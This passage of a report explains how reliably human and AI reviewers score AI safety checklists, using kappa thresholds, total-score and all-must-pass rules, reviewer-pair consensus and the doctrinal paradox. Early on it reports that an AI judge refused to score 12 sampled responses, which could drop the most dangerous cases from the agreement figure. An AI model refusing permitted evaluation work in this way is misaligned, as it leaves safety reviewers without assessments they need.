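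Refusals can also make a sample one-sided. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a system that gathers test results relevant to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its two AI judges agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to score 12 of the sampled responses. If a model refuses to score the most dangerous responses, its agreement figure will leave out the ones that safety reviewers most need to assess.

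Researchers can improve agreement by rewriting the model's instructions, much as the PROBAST reviewers wrote rules for themselves. For *HelpBench* (2026), a test of models' advice on privacy, safety and security, the researchers had a model explain each mark it gave, then reworded the criteria until its scores stopped getting closer to theirs. This is a good way to find ambiguous wording, but it can also fit the wording to the examples used to revise it, so final agreement should be measured on new ones. Granqvist and colleagues tested their adjusted judge on examples they had held back, and its average alignment with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but the test had only ten questions.

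Agreement with people is also an imperfect standard, because people can share mistakes. Zhang and He (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five AI systems label 2,560 messages from teachers. The labels chosen by a model and a person overlapped much less (0.30 on the Jaccard coefficient) than those chosen by two people (0.52). But an expert who didn't know where the labels came from had no clear preference, choosing the human ones in 51.5% of comparisons and the AI ones in 48.5%. For several labels, the expert rejected the human consensus in favour of the models' reading. One expert's preferences don't settle who was right, and both researchers work for an education AI company. Still, a safety team could use the same kind of blind comparison, with a specialist judging each disagreement between a person and a model.

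## What does low agreement imply for the verdict on a system?

Low agreement between reviewers can leave the verdict on a system unchanged or make it little better than chance. The effect depends largely on the rule that turns answers into a verdict, and an agreement coefficient doesn't reflect that rule.

### How low is too low?

The most widely used labels for kappa come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Landis and Koch introduced them to discuss one example, in which two neurologists reviewed the records of 218 patients and sorted them into four categories, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same category for 43% of the patients in Winnipeg and 48% of those in New Orleans. The published counts give kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair" on the scale. Landis and Koch called their divisions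 "clearly arbitrary", but researchers have since applied them to many other subjects.

Klaus Krippendorff's cut-offs come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. He advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.800. He wants a higher minimum when lives depend on the result. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of text-analysis software, also covers a minimum of 0.900. Domenic Cicchetti, who helped to describe the kappa paradox, published a third set of cut-offs in 1994 for psychologists assessing clinical tests.

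The three sets can give very different impressions of the same figure:

| Coefficient | Landis and Koch | Cicchetti | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.35** | Fair | Poor | Too low |
| **0.55** | Moderate | Fair | Too low |
| **0.70** | Substantial | Good | Tentative conclusions only |
| **0.82** | Almost perfect | Excellent | Reliable enough |

These scales can't be used to decide how much agreement a particular organisation should accept. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that good agreement "will depend on the use to which the assessment will be put". A kappa of 0.55 might be enough for a researcher who wants to know whether disclosure is improving across 200 systems, because many individual errors will cancel out. The same kappa would be worrying if one reviewer's answers could keep a product off the market. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier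 developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

An organisation can set its own standard by deciding how often it would tolerate a different, equally qualified reviewer reaching the opposite verdict. It can then estimate how often that would happen under its scoring rule.

### When the verdict is a total score

In the 2025 Transparency Index, the two reviewers initially disagreed on an average of 10.6 of the 100 items for each company. Each disputed item adds a point to one reviewer's total but not to the other's. If it is random which reviewer awards each point, most of these points cancel out and the totals typically differ by about √10.6, or 3.3 points. If the same reviewer is always stricter, the totals differ by all 10.6 points.

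| Share of disputes in which the same reviewer is stricter | Typical difference between totals |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 3.3 points |
| **75%** | 6.0 points |
| **100%** | 10.6 points |

The Index's team hasn't published the direction of the disputes, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest.

These differences can change the order of companies with similar scores. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. Suppose one reviewer had produced those totals and a second disagreed on 10 or 11 items for each company, with each disagreement equally likely to raise or lower the score. The gap between the companies would typically shift by about 4.6 points, more than the 3.3 for a single total, because both totals can move. The second reviewer would put Alibaba level or ahead about one time in ten.

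If the second reviewer were instead always stricter and scored both companies, DeepSeek would get about 21 and Alibaba about 15. DeepSeek would stay ahead, although both might now miss a pass mark. If the stricter reviewer scored only DeepSeek and the more lenient one scored only Alibaba, the totals would be 21 and 26, and Alibaba would lead. An organisation that divides companies among its reviewers can therefore rank them wrongly even if every reviewer is consistent.

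The published gap is probably more reliable than this calculation suggests, because the Index's team discussed every dispute before settling the scores. Ten disputed items can't reverse a large gap, such as the one between IBM, which scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney, which each scored 14. Wan and colleagues sort the companies into three groups, with average scores of 78, 36 and 15. For the seven companies in the middle group, the grouping is more reliable than the exact rank.

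### When every item must pass

Some checklists fail a system if it misses a single item. Under this rule, small errors can do much more damage.

Suppose a system meets all 20 items on a checklist, and each of two reviewers has a 3% chance of wrongly failing each item, with all errors independent. They agree on an item if both pass it (0.97 × 0.97) or both wrongly fail it (0.03 × 0.03), so they agree on 94% of items. But a reviewer passes the system only if they pass all 20 items, and the chance of that is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. The chance that one reviewer passes the system and the other fails it is therefore 2 × 0.54 × 0.46, or 50%, the same as if each had decided by tossing a coin.

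The number of items makes a large difference:

| Items, all truly met | Chance that a reviewer wrongly fails the system | Chance of opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 14% | 24% |
| **10** | 26% | 39% |
| **20** | 46% | 50% |
| **50** | 78% | 34% |
| **100** | 95% | 9% |

With 100 items, the reviewers reach the same verdict 91% of the time, but that verdict is nearly always wrong. A study that measured only agreement on the final verdict would make the longest checklist look best.

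More careful reviewing is unlikely to solve the problem. To keep the chance of wrongly failing this system on a 20-item checklist below 5%, a reviewer could make no more than about one error in 390 items. Allowing one failed item would reduce the chance of opposite verdicts from 50% to 21%, but it would also pass systems with one real failing.

Another option is to count a failure only if both reviewers report it independently. This cuts the chance of wrongly failing the system to about 2%, but it also misses more real failures. If each reviewer would notice a particular failure 90% of the time, both would notice it only 81% of the time.

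Having an adjudicator check every failure that either reviewer reports is usually better. At least one of the two reviewers would notice the real failure 99% of the time, and a fully compliant system would produce only about one false alarm on average across a 20-item checklist. This works if the evidence can show who is right. If the reviewers disagree about what the item requires, the adjudicator only adds a third opinion.

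The all-must-pass rule is much more reliable when a system has several real failings, because a reviewer needs to notice only one of them. A pass is therefore usually stronger evidence than a fail based on a single item. An organisation that fears missing a danger may reasonably accept some false alarms if it checks them before publishing a verdict.

### A consensus score may change with another pair

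Most organisations publish the answers that reviewers agreed on after discussion. Hartling, Hamm and Milne (2012) argue in *Validity and Inter-Rater Reliability Testing of Quality Assessment Instruments* that agreement between the consensus answers of different pairs of reviewers is therefore more meaningful than agreement between two individuals. Nobody seems to have measured agreement between pairs for AI safety checklists, but medical researchers have measured it for tools that rate how likely a study is to be biased.

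In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues, 2014), pairs of reviewers from a panel of six re-rated 109 physical therapy trials that had already been rated in 17 Cochrane reviews. The pairs worked without seeing the earlier ratings and then settled their differences. Both they and the Cochrane reviewers used Cochrane's Risk of Bias tool, which has reviewers rate aspects of a trial as low, unclear or high risk. As with PROBAST, the worst of these ratings decides the overall one.

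| | Kappa between two panel members | Kappa between the panel's consensus and Cochrane's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **Generating the random sequence** | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| **Concealing the next assignment** | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| **Handling incomplete data** | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| **Overall risk of bias** | 0.55 | 0.02 |

The panel's members agreed fairly well with each other, but their overall verdicts were almost unrelated to those of the Cochrane reviewers. The Cochrane reviewers rated 66 of 108 trials as high risk overall, compared with the panel's 31. They rated 45 trials "high" that the panel rated "unclear".

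The panel's own rules probably explain part of the gap. For example, if researchers had concealed treatment assignments in envelopes, the panel answered "unclear" unless the envelopes were numbered, opaque and sealed. The panel also rated a trial as high risk for incomplete data if more than 20% of patients dropped out.

The difference also affected the ratings of whole bodies of evidence. Armijo-Olivo and colleagues rated each of the 17 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of several trials) by the level of risk that applied to most of its trials. The two sets of ratings matched for at most four meta-analyses. The researchers report three matches, but they also list one pair of identical ratings as a disagreement.

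The kappa of 0.02 probably exaggerates how much two teams would differ if they had the same instructions. Twelve of the 17 Cochrane reviews didn't clearly say which outcome their ratings were for, so the groups may sometimes have rated different outcomes.

Hartling, Hamm and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Risk of Bias tool showed low reliability between individual reviewers*, ran a more controlled comparison. Pairs of reviewers at four centres rated the same 30 trials, and each pair agreed on a consensus rating. Kappa between the pairs' ratings was 0.60 for how the random sequence was generated, but only 0.05 to 0.37 for the other domains. For two individual reviewers rating a larger set of trials, kappa was 0.79 for sequence generation and 0.24 to 0.37 for the other domains.

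Most disagreements arose because reviewers interpreted the tool differently, not because they found different information in the papers. In one case, all four pairs of reviewers found the same description of who knew which treatment patients were receiving, but two pairs rated the risk as low, one as unclear and one as high.

Some caution is warranted with these kappas because the individual and consensus figures come from different sets of trials. Also, only one of the 154 trials in the project had a low overall risk of bias, so lopsided ratings may have lowered some of the kappas.

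Saadi, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools*, tested agreement by comparing published reviews instead of running an experiment. They found 171 studies that several reviews had rated with ROBINS-I, a tool for studies that don't assign treatments at random, and compared only ratings for the same outcome. Different teams gave the same overall rating 63% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. That kappa is much better than 0.02, but more than a third of the overall ratings still depended on which team did the work.

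*Methodologically rigorous risk of bias tools*, a six-centre study, also found poor agreement on the overall ROBINS-I rating, both between individual reviewers and between the consensus ratings of two pairs. *Inter-rater reliability of AMSTAR is dependent on the pair of reviewers* reports kappas from 0.41 to 0.69 for different pairs using the same checklist for systematic reviews.

Discussion removes many slips, but it can also lead a pair to settle on an interpretation that another pair wouldn't adopt. To measure how much this affects an assessment of AI developers, the organisers could have a second pair, who had no contact with the first, assess a random sample of the companies, then compare the two pairs' final answers.

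### Unreliable scores are poor predictors

People often want a safety score to track something else, such as how many serious incidents a company will have. Low reliability limits how well it can do so:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the other measure)

A reviewer's random errors add variation to the scores that is unrelated to incidents, which weakens the observed correlation between the two. Even if the true correlation were perfect and researchers counted incidents without error, the observed correlation couldn't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. That maximum is 0.89 for a reliability of 0.80, and 0.52 for the single-reviewer reliability of 0.269 in the psychiatrist study.

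Suppose the true correlation between safety scores and incidents is 0.5. With perfectly reliable scores, a researcher would need about 29 companies for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the scores' reliability were 0.269, the observed correlation would shrink to 0.26 and the researcher would need about 115 companies, far more than develop leading AI models. A study might therefore find no relationship only because the scores were noisy.

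Hartling and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in treatment effects between medical trials with high, unclear and low risk of bias. They thought the most likely reason was that some categories contained too few trials. Unreliable risk-of-bias ratings may also have contributed, because they would weaken any real relationship between risk of bias and treatment effect.

A score with a reliability of 0.269 still contains some information. Stanford AIMS Lab argues that an evaluation that gives different results every time "cannot be measuring anything about the model", but that is true only if the results are completely unrelated to each other.

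The square root rule also assumes that reviewers' errors are unrelated to the outcome they are trying to predict. If reviewers know that a company has just had a serious incident and mark it down on every item, their scores will correlate with incidents for the wrong reason.

High reliability only raises the maximum correlation that scores can have with actual danger. Reviewers who all make the same mistakes could produce scores with a reliability of 1 and a correlation of zero with that danger. *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* faced this difficulty when testing whether training had made reviewers more accurate. It had no outside standard, so it compared each reviewer with the group's consensus and assumed that the consensus was correct.

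### Matching the response to the cause

An organisation that finds low agreement needs to know why before it changes the verdict. The pattern of answers often gives a good indication:

| What the organisers see | Probable cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviewer changes an answer after seeing a passage that the other found** | A slip | Adjudicate and correct the answer |
| **The same item divides reviewers on one system after another** | An unclear threshold | Define the threshold and rescore the item for every system |
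| **One reviewer says no more often on most items** | A difference in severity | Have the same people score every system, and practise on agreed examples |
| **Each reviewer understands the other's reason but still rejects it** | Different values | Publish both opinions and state which standard the verdict uses |

Rescoring every system matters because a new threshold can also change answers that nobody disputed. If the organisers apply the new threshold only to the company whose score was disputed, they hold that company to a different standard from its competitors.

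When reviewers disagree because their values differ, adjudicating to a single answer hides the dispute. Adjudication is appropriate when a reviewer has made a mistake, such as missing an appendix, and the mistaken answer isn't worth publishing as a minority opinion.

Some disputes will remain after adjudication. To test whether they affect the verdict, the organisers can calculate it twice, once counting every remaining dispute as a yes and once counting every one as a no. If a company has 61 undisputed yeses and four disputed items, its score is between 61 and 65. It clears a pass mark of 60 either way, so the organisers can announce the result without settling the disputes. If the pass mark is 63, the organisers should report that the verdict depends on the disputed items.

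A regulator may have to decide even when reviewers disagree. It can choose a default in advance, such as taking the stricter answer when a missed danger would be much worse than a delay. In doing so, the regulator chooses which mistake to risk, but this doesn't make the stricter reviewer right.

### Averaging or preserving disagreement

Averaging scores works well when reviewers are trying to measure the same thing and their errors are random. It also stops one unusually harsh or generous reviewer from deciding the result, and it gives customers and regulators a single figure to compare.

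Jafari and colleagues argue for preserving disagreement. They object to compromises between the psychiatrists' rival standards and warn that a model trained on averaged ratings might behave unpredictably or in a way that makes no therapeutic sense. They also cite DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which raters' demographic characteristics predicted their disagreements. An average of such ratings depends partly on which raters the organisers recruited.

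Preserving every disagreement would also let a company quote its most favourable reviewer, and would leave readers to work out which differences mattered. Not every disagreement reflects a difference in values. Publishing the psychiatrists' separate ratings, for example, wouldn't have made their ambiguous scale clearer.

The two approaches are compatible if the organisers publish the individual answers alongside the verdict and explain how they combined them. If the dispute is about values, a sentence explaining it is also useful. For example, the organisers might write that all three reviewers found the developer's own tests and two accepted them, but the third answered no because no outside organisation had confirmed the results.

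They also have to decide what to combine. In this invented example, three reviewers apply a checklist on which every item must pass:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1** | no | yes | yes | fail |
| **Reviewer 2** | yes | no | yes | fail |
| **Reviewer 3** | yes | yes | no | fail |
| **Majority on each item** | yes | yes | yes | pass |

Suppose a system must pass every checklist item, and each of three reviewers fails it on a different item. All three would fail the system, but it passes if the organisers take a majority vote on each item. The same thing can happen when several judges decide a case, and legal scholars call it the doctrinal paradox. If each "no" was a mistake, voting item by item gives the right result, but if each reviewer was a specialist who noticed a real problem that the other two lacked the expertise to see, the system should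 fail. The votes are identical in both cases, so the organisers have to read the reviewers' reasons to tell them apart.
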